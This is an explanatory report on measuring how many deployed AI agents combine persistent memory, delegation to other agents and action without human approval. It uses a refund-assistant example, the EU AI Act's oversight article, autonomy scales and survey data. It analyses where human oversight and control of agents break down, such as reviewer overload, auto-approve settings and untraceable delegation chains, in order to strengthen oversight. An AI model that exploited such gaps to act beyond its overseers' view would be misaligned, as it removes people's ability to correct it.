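# Measuring how fast deployed AI systems are moving to autonomous multi-agent operation

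## What autonomous multi-agent operation means and which oversight it strains

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing a customer's record. A chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, while an agent can look up the parcel, write to the courier and refund the customer. Companies use agents in software development, customer service, accounting, recruitment and other work, with very different degrees of supervision. Some agents keep nothing once a task is over, work alone and wait for a person's consent before every step, but others remember earlier work, pass tasks to other agents and act without asking. Autonomous multi-agent operation is the combination of memory, delegation and action without consent in one system. The joint share is the share of systems that have all three at once.

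The joint share matters because people designed much of today's supervision, in law and in company practice, for more tightly controlled agents. Every form of supervision depends on oversight assumptions, which are the conditions that must be true for it to work. For example, a rule that a manager must approve each payment works only if payments can't go out before the manager approves them.

The definition of an agent by its tools follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models. Its researchers noted that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and chose one that lets them count tool calls. A tool call is one use of one tool by an agent.

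### A refund assistant in four stages

Suppose an online shop installs an assistant for the clerk who handles refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The assistant looks up the order, opens the refund policy, checks the customer's photograph and drafts a refund of €40. If the clerk agrees, it submits the payment. The assistant makes four tool calls, three to read information and one to submit the payment. The last call uses an action tool, which is a tool that changes something outside the agent. The shop runs the assistant with per-action approval, which means a person must agree to each action before the agent takes it. The assistant retains no information after the clerk closes the window.

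Supervising this assistant is easy because four assumptions hold:

- A person sees each action before it takes effect.
- Anyone who later asks about an action can trace it to one agent and one responsible person.
- The session ends, and the assistant's errors end with it.
- There are few enough actions for a person to review.

The shop then gives the assistant persistent memory, which is information that an agent stores and reuses after a session ends. The assistant no longer has to ask every morning which courier the shop uses. But suppose the clerk once refunds a lamp without a photograph, as a favour to a regular customer, and the assistant stores this as the way to handle broken lamps. Every later draft about a broken lamp starts from that error, and the clerk who reads one sees a plausible refund, with no sign of the faulty note behind it. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith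 and colleagues (2026) describe the general risk that a long-running agent accumulates minor changes that together take the system outside the bounds within which it was assessed.

How much the shop loses depends on what persists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes the context of a conversation, memory of past episodes, a task record from which an agent can resume, a learned skill, and lasting authority to act. People may mean any of these when they report that an agent "has memory". A list of unfinished refunds does little harm, since the clerk can read it and cross items off. A stored rule is worse, and a login that stays valid overnight is a different problem, because the assistant can then act when nobody has opened a session.

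Next, the assistant begins to hand checks to other agents. It asks an agent at the payment company whether the customer's history suggests fraud, and an agent at the courier whether the parcel was damaged on the way. This is called peer delegation, in which one agent hands a task to another, which carries it out with its own tools. The assistant may also start a subagent, an agent that it directs within the shop's own system, to examine the photograph. If a wrong refund then goes out, the payment company's agent may have misread the history, the courier's agent may have answered about a different parcel, or the assistant may have left out a detail that both needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes this last kind of failure among agents that work together. In such chains, as Nannini and colleagues observe, no person sees the intermediate results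 one by one, and several companies share the responsibility. If the assistant picks its helpers while it runs, nobody will have included them in the original risk assessment.

Delegation makes tracing harder but not impossible. If each agent logs what it received and returned, under an identity that the others can check, an investigator can rebuild the chain afterwards. Tracing is less of a problem with a subagent, because the shop remains answerable for everything inside its own system. Two open standards now make it easier to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. But connecting agents does not supply the logs or the identity checks. Zhu and Cai conclude that both standards help systems work together and that neither makes the delegation trustworthy.

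Delegation also multiplies the number of actions. Say the shop handles 500 refunds a day. At four tool calls each, that is 2,000 calls, and a clerk who spent ten seconds reviewing each call would need about five and a half hours. If three helpers each make five more calls, each refund takes 19 calls. Reviewing all 9,500 daily calls would then take more than 26 hours, or more than three clerks' full working days. The shop would sensibly stop reviewing lookups and review only the 500 payments, which takes less than an hour and a half. One person can do that, but they would be approving payments based on checks that nobody has read. Real agents can strain a reviewer further because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they produce intermediate steps faster than people can properly review them. People who approve one request after another may also stop looking closely.

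Finally, the shop switches the assistant to auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking for approval each time. The assistant now pays refunds without anyone seeing them first.

People can still oversee an agent without approving each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action by default. Anthropic found that experienced users turn this off more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. The company interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that what matters is whether a person is in a position to step in, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The argument is good for code, because programmers can test and compare code before they release it, and Anthropic concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise in this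 way. It is weaker for payments, because a clerk who monitors completed refunds can stop the next one but has to ask customers to send back money already refunded.

The three changes weaken oversight most when combined. While approval is on, the clerk might notice that drafts about lamps have become generous. Without memory, a mistaken payment is more likely to stay a single mistake, and without delegation an investigator has only one log to read. Once the shop has made all three changes, one faulty note can lead to a long run of payments, backed by checks from other companies' agents, before a person looks at any of them. The quantity to measure is therefore the share of systems that combine memory, delegation and missing approval, which can't be worked out from a separate figure for each.

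### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Legal duties of human oversight depend on the same kinds of condition. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk class covers listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

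In the shop, each of these abilities depends on something that was lost in the later stages. A clerk can monitor actions only if there are few enough for a person to follow. The clerk can override a payment only if they see it in time, and can reverse it only if the money is recoverable. A stop button halts the shop's assistant but may not halt a check already under way at the courier, and the faulty note about lamps will still be there when the assistant restarts.

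Even so, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Only for remote biometric identification must people confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and then at least two must do so, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. A provider could therefore argue that live monitoring, or an audit after the fact, is enough. Nannini and colleagues treat this as an open question. They read the article as written with a fairly bounded system in mind, and expect that either regulators will interpret it to allow such methods or the EU will have to amend it. They add that no validated method yet exists for judging whether oversight matches the risk along a chain of agents. They report that the problem has also come up in the US, where the standards agency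 NIST, when it launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, said that meaningful real-time oversight of long-running autonomous processes is practically impossible.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more sceptical. They call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An automatic shutdown needs triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may be impossible to restore after an irreversible action. They also find a gap between the duties of the provider and those of the deployer, the organisation using the system. The provider must design oversight measures and may leave some for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign competent people and monitor the system, but has no clear duty to implement the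 provider's measures. A provider's documents may therefore describe an approval step that many customers have switched off, so these documents are poor evidence for the joint share.

Article 14 does not cover an ordinary refund assistant. Nannini and colleagues class a customer-service agent that processes refunds as subject to transparency and data-protection rules, and as high-risk only if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. An agent that ranks job applicants, by contrast, is high-risk by default. The law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems also apply to agents, and describes officials' thinking on the subject as "only preliminary". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines call for complex and agentic systems to be assessed as a whole.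 This should make it harder to avoid the high-risk class by dividing one system into several agents.

Article 14 also does not apply yet. The EU has kept its wording but postponed its start, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The amending regulation moves the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product-safety law. Systems already in service on the new dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Much of any move to autonomous operation could therefore happen before anyone has to comply. Nannini and colleagues also note that the Commission has not said whether gradual drift in an agent that changes only through what it remembers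 can count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

### What models can do and what deployers let them do

The refund assistant could have run on the same model through all four stages while the shop changed the surrounding software and the assistant's permissions. Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a configuration of four parts: the model, the software that manages its memory and tools, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. A deployer can give broad credentials to a weak model and no authority to a capable one. Test scores are evidence about the model, but the joint share depends on how deployers configure the other three parts.

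The autonomy that models can handle may far exceed the autonomy they exercise in practice, a gap Anthropic calls "deployment overhang". As an illustration, it cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But in Claude Code around the start of 2026, only about one stretch of uninterrupted work in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while the Claude Code figure is the time the agent ran. A better sign of the gap is that the longest stretches grew steadily across model releases. If new capability alone were driving the growth, they should have jumped with each release.

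For a forecast, an overhang means that the joint share can rise quickly without any new model, because many deployers change a setting, or stay flat while models improve. Benchmark results may indicate how high the share could rise, but how fast it rises depends on trust, habit, product defaults and the effort review takes.

### Why the joint share has to be inferred

A leading indicator changes before the thing it helps predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. In the shop, someone has to connect the assistant to the payment system before it can make its first unapproved payment, so a rise in the number of payment tools companies install could give early warning of a rise in the joint share. Complaints about wrong refunds come later, and published incident reports later still. Early signals are less certain, because a shop may install the payment tool and never let the assistant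 use it alone. Whether a measure leads or lags also depends on what it is used to predict. The frequency of auto-approve may lead incidents, but it gives little warning of a change in the joint share because it is one of the components of that share.

Ideally, a record would show, for every deployed system, whether it has memory, whether it delegates and whether a person approves its actions. No known source keeps such a record or measures the joint share directly, and even a large model provider would struggle to do so. Anthropic can examine individual tool calls from thousands of customers on its public interface for developers, but it cannot reliably link those calls into sessions and has little view of the systems that customers build around them. A person may review an agent's work where the company cannot see it. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but this is a single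 product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

Another approach is to inspect the agents themselves. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes how to score the code that runs an agent without running the agent. This method could rate any system whose code an inspector can obtain, but calculating a share from the ratings would require a representative sample of deployed systems, along with the settings their owners actually use. Until someone collects that sample, estimates of the joint share have to come from sources that each cover only part of it: surveys, providers' usage data, counts of tools, and incident reports.

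## Defining the share to be measured

An analyst can combine surveys, usage data and tool counts only if they all measure the same share. Four choices define the joint share: which systems to count, what to treat as one unit, how to test for each of the three properties, and which period to cover. Each choice can change the result by more than a real trend would.

### The population

A careless definition of the population can determine the measured share in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and evaluate agents, quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Counting only such systems excludes many supervised ones. The term "agentic AI" creates the same problem for measuring delegation. It generally refers to systems of several coordinated agents, according to *Can we create a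 clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site. If the population includes only those systems, almost all of them will delegate, because they were selected for having several coordinated agents.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products. To qualify, a product had to work with at least intermediate autonomy, make three or more tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change things outside itself. These rules are sensible for a study of powerful agents, but a share of autonomous systems calculated from the list would be too high for agents in general. The index also leaves out companies' internal systems and agents built for one field, so the online shop's refund assistant would not appear. Where a product lets customers build their own agents, the index records the most capable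 version that a customer could readily set up, which may differ from what most customers run.

A better population for the joint share is every agent in real use that has at least one action tool, however closely people supervise it. Without the action-tool condition, an agent that only looks things up would count as running without approval, even though it does nothing for a person to approve. The population should include in-house systems and exclude tests and demonstrations, though these can be hard to exclude. Anthropic, for example, could not separate real use from testing in its public API traffic.

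The analyst also has to decide what counts as one deployment. A workable rule is to count an agent set-up once for each person or team that controls its settings. Two shops that buy the same refund assistant count as two deployments. Forty clerks who share an assistant under settings fixed by their manager count as one, while forty programmers who each choose their own approval settings count as forty. Replacing the model with a newer one doesn't create a new deployment if the memory, delegation and approval settings stay the same.

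### The unit of count

Suppose a firm runs 100 deployments. In 95 of them, people supervise the agent closely and it makes 100 tool calls a day. The other five have all three properties, and each makes 10,000 calls a day.

| Unit of count | Autonomous | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with at least one autonomous deployment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Deployments | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Tool calls per day | 50,000 | 59,500 | 84% |

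All three figures are correct. A yes-or-no survey of whether firms use autonomous agents would record 100% here, and would still do so if the firm shut down four of the five.

If a fraction *p* of deployments is autonomous and each makes *r* times as many calls as a supervised one, the autonomous share of calls is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). In the example, *p* is 0.05 and *r* is 100. Even if *r* were only 19, the five autonomous deployments would make half of all calls. Large ratios are plausible because an agent that never waits for a person can run overnight. Anthropic warns that its own sample of individual tool calls over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly.

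The units also respond differently to change. If five more deployments become autonomous and make 10,000 calls a day each, the share of deployments doubles to 10%, but the share of calls rises only from 84% to 92%. If instead a software update lets the original five do the same work with half the calls, their share of calls falls to 72%, even though their supervision hasn't changed.

The share could also be measured in tokens, agent-hours or sessions. Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, increase when an agent handles long documents, whether or not it does anything consequential. Agent-hours depend on a model's speed, and Anthropic sells a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster. They also differ from elapsed time, because three subagents working in parallel for ten minutes use thirty agent-minutes. Sessions are useful where people change settings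 between tasks, as programmers often do.

The right unit depends on the question. Tool calls, especially calls to action tools, indicate how much activity happens without approval and how many reviewers it would take to restore approval. Organisations are the natural unit for a regulator planning inspections. For the joint share itself, deployments are the best headline unit because people decide on memory, delegation and approval for each deployment. Organisations are the worst unit for this purpose, because a firm may truthfully answer that it has agents with memory, agents that delegate and agents that act without approval, even if these are three different systems and none combines all three features.

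### Why no published scale is enough

It would save work to borrow an existing scale of autonomy. Such scales are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled work under the sea. For today's agents, that framework adopts the levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define by the role left to the user:

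1. An operator plans and directs the work. The agent acts only when asked, or after the user approves its suggestion.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
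5. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The scale is relevant to approval, but its labels can mislead. At the level one step below full autonomy, the "approver" does not approve each action. Only the operator level comes close to per-action approval. The scale has no criterion for memory, so an agent at any level may remember everything or nothing. It also doesn't record delegation, even though its definition of a user includes other AI systems as well as people. An agent could therefore be at the lowest level of autonomy while taking all its orders from another agent, with no person involved.

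Feng and colleagues also propose finding an agent's level by running it alone on a set of tasks, then gradually adding help until it reaches a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, whereas the joint share depends on how much supervision it gets.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions instead of a single scale. Autonomy runs from none to full, on a scale adapted from self-driving cars. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity covers the ability to break a large aim into parts, and generality covers the range of tasks. Efficacy supports the condition about action tools, since an agent that can only observe scores zero in every environment. But neither memory nor delegation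 is a dimension. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of the tools built for agents, treats memory as one of several things that determine goal complexity, so a high goal complexity score wouldn't show whether an agent remembers anything between sessions.

Researchers leave out memory partly because they have no common name for it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found it in one work as "temporal coherence" and in others under headings such as learning from past interactions. Lassiter and Bent include temporal coherence among their five dimensions, but define it as logical consistency across memory, context and intent. An agent could be consistent in this sense within one conversation and keep nothing afterwards.

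Two other schemes go further. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) separates how much autonomy a person gives one agent from how many agents run and who coordinates them. The second axis records delegation between agents only at its high end, where a manager agent assigns the work. In the middle, a person may be running several agents that never interact. Zhu and Cai grade the authority that people give a system and what persists over time, but have no separate grade for work passed between agents.

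| Scale | Approval | Delegation between agents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, through the user's role | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Partly, under autonomy | No | No |
| Lassiter and Bent | Partly, under autonomy | No | Partly, under temporal coherence |
| Osmani | Yes, under agency | Yes, at the high end of orchestration | No |
| Zhu and Cai | Yes, under delegated authority | No | Yes, under temporal persistence |

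Combining scores from different scales is risky even where the scales cover the same property. Staufer and colleagues, for example, match Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 with Feng and colleagues' level 2. One product can also span most of a scale. Staufer and colleagues place Claude Code anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on its mode. They place HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which companies build their own agents, at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent and at level 5 once the agent starts automatically. An analyst should therefore record the three properties separately for each deployment, as they were in that deployment.

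### Strict and loose tests

Each property needs two tests, a strict one that admits only clear cases and a loose one that admits anything that arguably qualifies. If both give a similar share, the choice between them hardly matters. If they give 4% and 35%, readers need to know that before comparing the result with anyone else's.

For persistent memory, the strict test is that the agent itself saved information in one session and used it for a new task in a later one. The loose test is that any information from an earlier session reached a later one, whoever saved it. If the clerk wrote a saved preferences file, it passes only the loose test, because the clerk knows what it contains. If the refund assistant wrote the file, as it did the faulty note about broken lamps, it passes the strict test, because errors can build up in it without anyone adding them. A memory feature that nobody has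 switched on passes neither test.

Unfinished work is another borderline case. Claude Code has an experimental feature in which several agents work as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the team's task list stays on the user's computer so that a resumed session keeps its tasks. That passes only the loose test, since the agents are continuing an old job. Among business records, a refund amount logged in the order database passes the loose test at most, but a free-text note in the same database on how to treat a customer passes the strict test if the assistant later acts on it. For agents that run continuously and have no obvious sessions, each new trigger, such as an incoming email, can count as the start of one.

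An agent passes the loose test for peer delegation if it handed a task to any other agent with its own tools, including a subagent. It passes the strict test only if the receiving agent was not under its direction, which rules out ordinary subagents. The payment company's agent counts as a peer under the strict test because the shop's assistant can ask it for a fraud check but can't control how it does the check.

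In Claude Code, the difference between passing the loose test and passing the strict one can be small. Ordinary subagents do a job and return the result to the agent that started them. Agents in a team share a task list, pick up tasks on their own and message each other directly. Team members should pass the strict test, because they can take on work that the lead agent never assigned to them. Some ordinary subagents can also message each other, but they pass only the loose test, because sharing a finding is not the same as handing over a task. When the team feature is on, a subagent starts as a team member if the model gives it a name, and the software doesn't ask the user to confirm. Users may therefore have teams without knowing it, so logs are better evidence than users' answers.

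An agent may also ask another AI system a question, which is delegation only if that system uses its own tools to find the answer. This is sometimes impossible to tell from the caller's side, because what looks like a simple tool may run an agent. The analyst should mark such cases as unknown.

The third property is the absence of per-action approval. Under the strict test, no call to an action tool waits for a person's approval. Under the loose test, at least one kind of action goes ahead without it. Lookups don't count, so a clerk who approves every payment but no searches is still giving per-action approval. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. If such an agent fills in and sends other forms without asking, it passes the loose test but fails the strict one. The same is true of an agent whose user has clicked "always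 allow" for one kind of action.

Approving a plan does not count as approving actions, because a plan to "refactor the login module" leaves the agent to choose every edit. Osmani cites an Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which people made around 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made around 80% of the execution decisions. Approving a plan should count if the plan lists the exact actions, such as ten refunds with names and amounts, and the software blocks everything else. In Claude Code's teams, the software approves a team member's plan at once, without the lead agent reviewing it, but the member's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts, so someone who looked only at the plan would wrongly conclude that nobody was approving anything.

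The approval must also come from a person. Osmani describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent. That may catch errors, but it does not count as per-action approval, and neither does a person's ability to interrupt. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a four-level scale from the OECD that puts the boundary in the right place, between a system that proceeds only if a person approves and one that proceeds unless a person stops it. A person who clicks "yes" without reading still counts as approving, because the test concerns how the system is configured. The quality of the review needs a separate measure.

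### The period

People change settings, so the three properties must be present in the same session. An agent that used memory in March and auto-approve in June may never have combined them. A reasonable rule is to count a deployment if it had all three in more than half of the sessions in which it used an action tool. A short window, such as one week in each quarter, works better than a whole year because people may change a deployment's settings several times in a year.

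To measure change, an analyst should use the same tests each time and report the change among deployments present in both periods as well as the change overall. If five of 100 deployments are autonomous and 100 new supervised ones appear, the joint share halves to 2.5%, although the same five agents are still running unsupervised. Something like this may have happened in Claude Code. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests the larger and more varied user base as one possible reason.

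### What separate shares reveal about the joint share

Most sources cover one property at a time. Suppose an analyst knows the share *a* of deployments with persistent memory, the share *b* with peer delegation and the share *c* without per-action approval, all for the same population, unit and period. These figures limit the possible values of the joint share *j* but do not determine it.

The upper limit is the smallest of the three, because every deployment that has all three properties belongs to each group. For the lower limit, it helps to count the deployments that fail. A share 1 − *a* lacks memory, 1 − *b* lacks delegation and 1 − *c* still has approval. These failures rule out the most deployments when no deployment fails twice, in which case they add up to 3 − *a* − *b* − *c*. The rest, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2, must have all three properties. If that number is negative, the lower limit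 is zero:

max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*a*, *b*, *c*)

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. With shares of 50%, 30% and 40%, which add up to 120%, the joint share could be anything from 0 to 30%. With shares of 80%, 70% and 75%, which add up to 225%, it lies between 25% and 70%. In a set of 100 deployments, the second group of shares means that 20 lack memory, 30 lack delegation and 25 still have approval. If these are all different deployments, 75 are ruled out and 25 have all three properties. If the 20 and the 25 all fall within the 30, 70 have all three. Separate figures are not enough to show that any fully autonomous systems exist unless the three shares add up to more than 200%, which requires at least two of the properties to each be present in more than half of deployments.

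The share of deployments with all three properties equals the product of the separate shares if the properties are independent, meaning that having one makes the others neither more nor less likely. For shares of 50%, 30% and 40%, the product is 6%. But the properties probably aren't independent. Suppose that 25 of 100 deployments belong to advanced users, and that each property appears in 20 of those 25. Among the other 75, memory appears in 30, delegation in 10 and missing approval in 20. The totals are still 50, 30 and 40, but even if the properties are independent within each group, about 14% of deployments have all three, more than twice the product.

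Some evidence supports this kind of clustering. On Anthropic's public interface, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Memory and extra agents probably also help most on complex tasks. But the properties can also exclude each other. Claude Code can't start team members when it runs without a user present, so some of its least supervised sessions can't use that form of delegation. A company might also keep approval switched on specifically for agents that deal with outsiders. The product of the three shares could therefore be too high or too low.

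Figures for pairs of properties narrow the range considerably. In the example with 50%, 30% and 40%, suppose a survey also finds that 25% of deployments have both memory and delegation, and that 20% have delegation without per-action approval. Both groups lie within the 30% that delegate. Their shares add up to 45%, so they must overlap by at least 15 percentage points, and the overlap can't exceed the smaller group's 20%. The joint share is therefore between 15% and 20%, instead of between 0 and 30%. A survey organisation that already asks about all three properties could publish such figures without adding questions, provided that its questions concern a single system.

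Checking all three properties directly in a random sample is better still. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen deployments have all three, the estimate is 15%, with a margin of error of about five points. Three separate surveys of thousands of firms could not give as precise an estimate. However, a random sample is hard to draw because nobody has a list of all deployments.

Staufer and colleagues record "None" when they confirmed that a feature was absent and "None found" when they found no public information about it. Counting "None found" as "None" would bias the share downwards. If 15 of 100 deployments clearly have all three properties and the status of another 10 is unknown, the share should be reported as 15% to 25%.

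### A specification to copy

1. Population: all agents in real use that have at least one action tool, including in-house systems and excluding tests and demonstrations.
2. Unit: the deployment, meaning one agent set-up under one person or team that controls its settings. Report the share of action-tool calls alongside it.
3. Period: the same week in each quarter.
4. Persistent memory. Strict: the agent used information that it had saved itself in an earlier session for a new task. Loose: any information from an earlier session reached a later one.
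5. Peer delegation. Strict: the agent handed a task to an agent that has its own tools and that it does not direct. Loose: as above, but subagents count.
6. No per-action approval. Strict: no action-tool call waited for a person. Loose: at least one kind of action went ahead without a person's consent. Approval of a plan counts only if the plan lists the exact actions and the software blocks all others.
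7. Joint test: all three properties were present together in more than half of the sessions in which the agent used an action tool.
8. Results: the number of deployments examined, the share under the strict tests and under the loose tests, and each share with unknown cases counted first as failing and then as passing.
9. Change: the difference in percentage points since the previous quarter, for all deployments and for those present in both quarters.
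10. Separate sources: if no source covers all three properties in the same deployments, give the upper and lower limits instead of multiplying the shares.

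## Judging surveys of companies and developers

A survey could measure the joint share directly by asking people about memory, delegation and approval in one deployment. The best-known surveys of AI agents ask broader questions, such as whether a company uses agents or trusts them. Their headline figures for autonomy in 2026 range from 7% to 59%. Most of that gap comes from differences in who answered and how the questions were worded.

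### Six checks

The first thing to check about a survey is who answered it. An executive may know the company's policy but not the settings its programmers use, and a programmer may know only one team's settings. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make. Few respondents could know such a figure without a log of every decision, so it probably reflects their impressions.

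It also matters who paid for a survey, because a sponsor can influence which questions are asked and which answers reach the press. HFS Research (2026) surveyed 505 executives at some of the world's largest companies and found that only 7% ran AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. According to HFS Research, the technology services firm Altimetrik commissioned the study, and its chief executive used the results to argue that companies must redesign accountability. The 7% figure may still be accurate, but the sponsor's involvement is a reason to read the survey question before quoting it.

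A survey's results also depend on how it defines an agent. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 84% of business leaders had come across products sold as agents that were really chatbots. ChapsVision is a software vendor with an interest in that finding, but such mislabeling does happen. If a questionnaire doesn't define the term, some respondents will count chatbots as agents.

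It helps to check whether a survey result combines what companies do with what they plan or feel. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that only 6% of companies fully trust agents to run their core processes alone. The figure comes from a survey of 603 leaders sponsored by Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell agent tools. A company can let an agent issue refunds without fully trusting it, so the 6% doesn't measure how many companies let agents act alone.

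The number of people who answered a question matters more than the size of the survey. PYMNTS (2026) reported that 63.3% of product chiefs still resisted giving agents active permissions in November 2025, a smaller share than in August. The August survey had 60 respondents, according to PYMNTS's *From Zero to Beta* (2025). If the November survey was the same size, 63.3% is 38 people, and one person changing their answer would move the result by 1.7 points.

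Successive waves of a survey can be compared only if the question wording, the kind of respondent and the base (the group the percentages are calculated from) stay the same.

### What developers reported in 2025

The most detailed survey of working agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which questioned the people who build them. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey between 28 July and 29 October 2025. They recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course on agents, an industry meetup and social networks. Of 306 valid responses, they kept the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot with real users. The results describe 2025, when the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

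The three results most relevant to autonomy are each based on fewer than the full 86 systems, because every question was optional and respondents did not all see the same questions.

| Result | Systems | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 | 68% | 12 points |
| Relies on people to check whether outputs are correct | 31 | 74% | 15 points |
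| Mainly serves people, not other software | 67 | 92.5% | 6 points |

The margins of error are calculated as if the respondents were a random sample of deployed agents, which they are not. They also leave out the uncertainty from missing answers. Of the 86 systems, 60 have an answer for number of steps, and 41 of those ran at most ten. Depending on how many of the other 26 ran longer, the share of all 86 that ran at most ten steps could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. For human checking, where 55 answers are missing, the range is 27% to 91%.

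The 68% figure does not measure how many agents had approval for each action. The refund assistant makes four tool calls for each refund, so it stays under ten steps even if it pays the customer at once and the clerk only reads a summary afterwards. A limit on steps means a person returns to the work often, but not necessarily before the agent has changed anything. The same survey's finding that 47% of systems ran fewer than five steps has the same limitation.

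The 74% is the share of teams that used human checking, not the share that used it as their main method. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that these systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods. About 52% also used another AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The figure also covers checks during development and after the agent has acted, as well as approval beforehand.

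Only five of the 67 systems mainly served other software, which includes ordinary programs as well as agents, so at most five worked mainly for other agents. Delegation may still have been more common, because an agent that serves a person can pass work to other agents.

The interviews are better evidence on approval, although there were only 20. Sixteen teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. Only one let an agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with automatic checks. Some teams gave agents read-only access, and in one case an agent recommended fixes that engineers then carried out. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. This fits Anthropic's idea of a deployment overhang, in which agents exercise less autonomy than their models could handle.

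The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since many respondents came from an agent conference or course. If enthusiasts allow more autonomy than other people, ordinary deployments in 2025 were more tightly controlled than these figures suggest. The funding is unlikely to have pushed the results towards caution, because the donors included Amazon, Google and IBM, which sell agents or the models behind them. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The results are most useful as a picture of what careful teams did in 2025.

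### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

The technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed organisations in June, July and August 2026. It asked whether they would let an agent put a code or system change into production (the live system that customers or staff use) based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported that in August, 56% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed this or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July.

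In August, only 32% of these organisations already allowed some low-risk changes without human review. The 56% also includes the 24% that were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

Chance alone can produce a difference between two samples. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in two random samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the 95% margin of error for the change is:

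1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With 100 respondents in each wave, a fall from 75% to 56% has a margin of error of 13 points, so the true fall is probably between 6 and 32 points. With 40 in each wave, the margin is 20 points, and there may have been no fall.

The real samples were closer to 100. The August wave had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. A commentary by Renascence puts the July wave at 108 respondents. If 16% of those also had no agents, 91 remain, and the margin of error is just under 13 points. If all 108 had agents, the margin is 12 points. Either way, a 19-point fall is larger than chance would normally produce.

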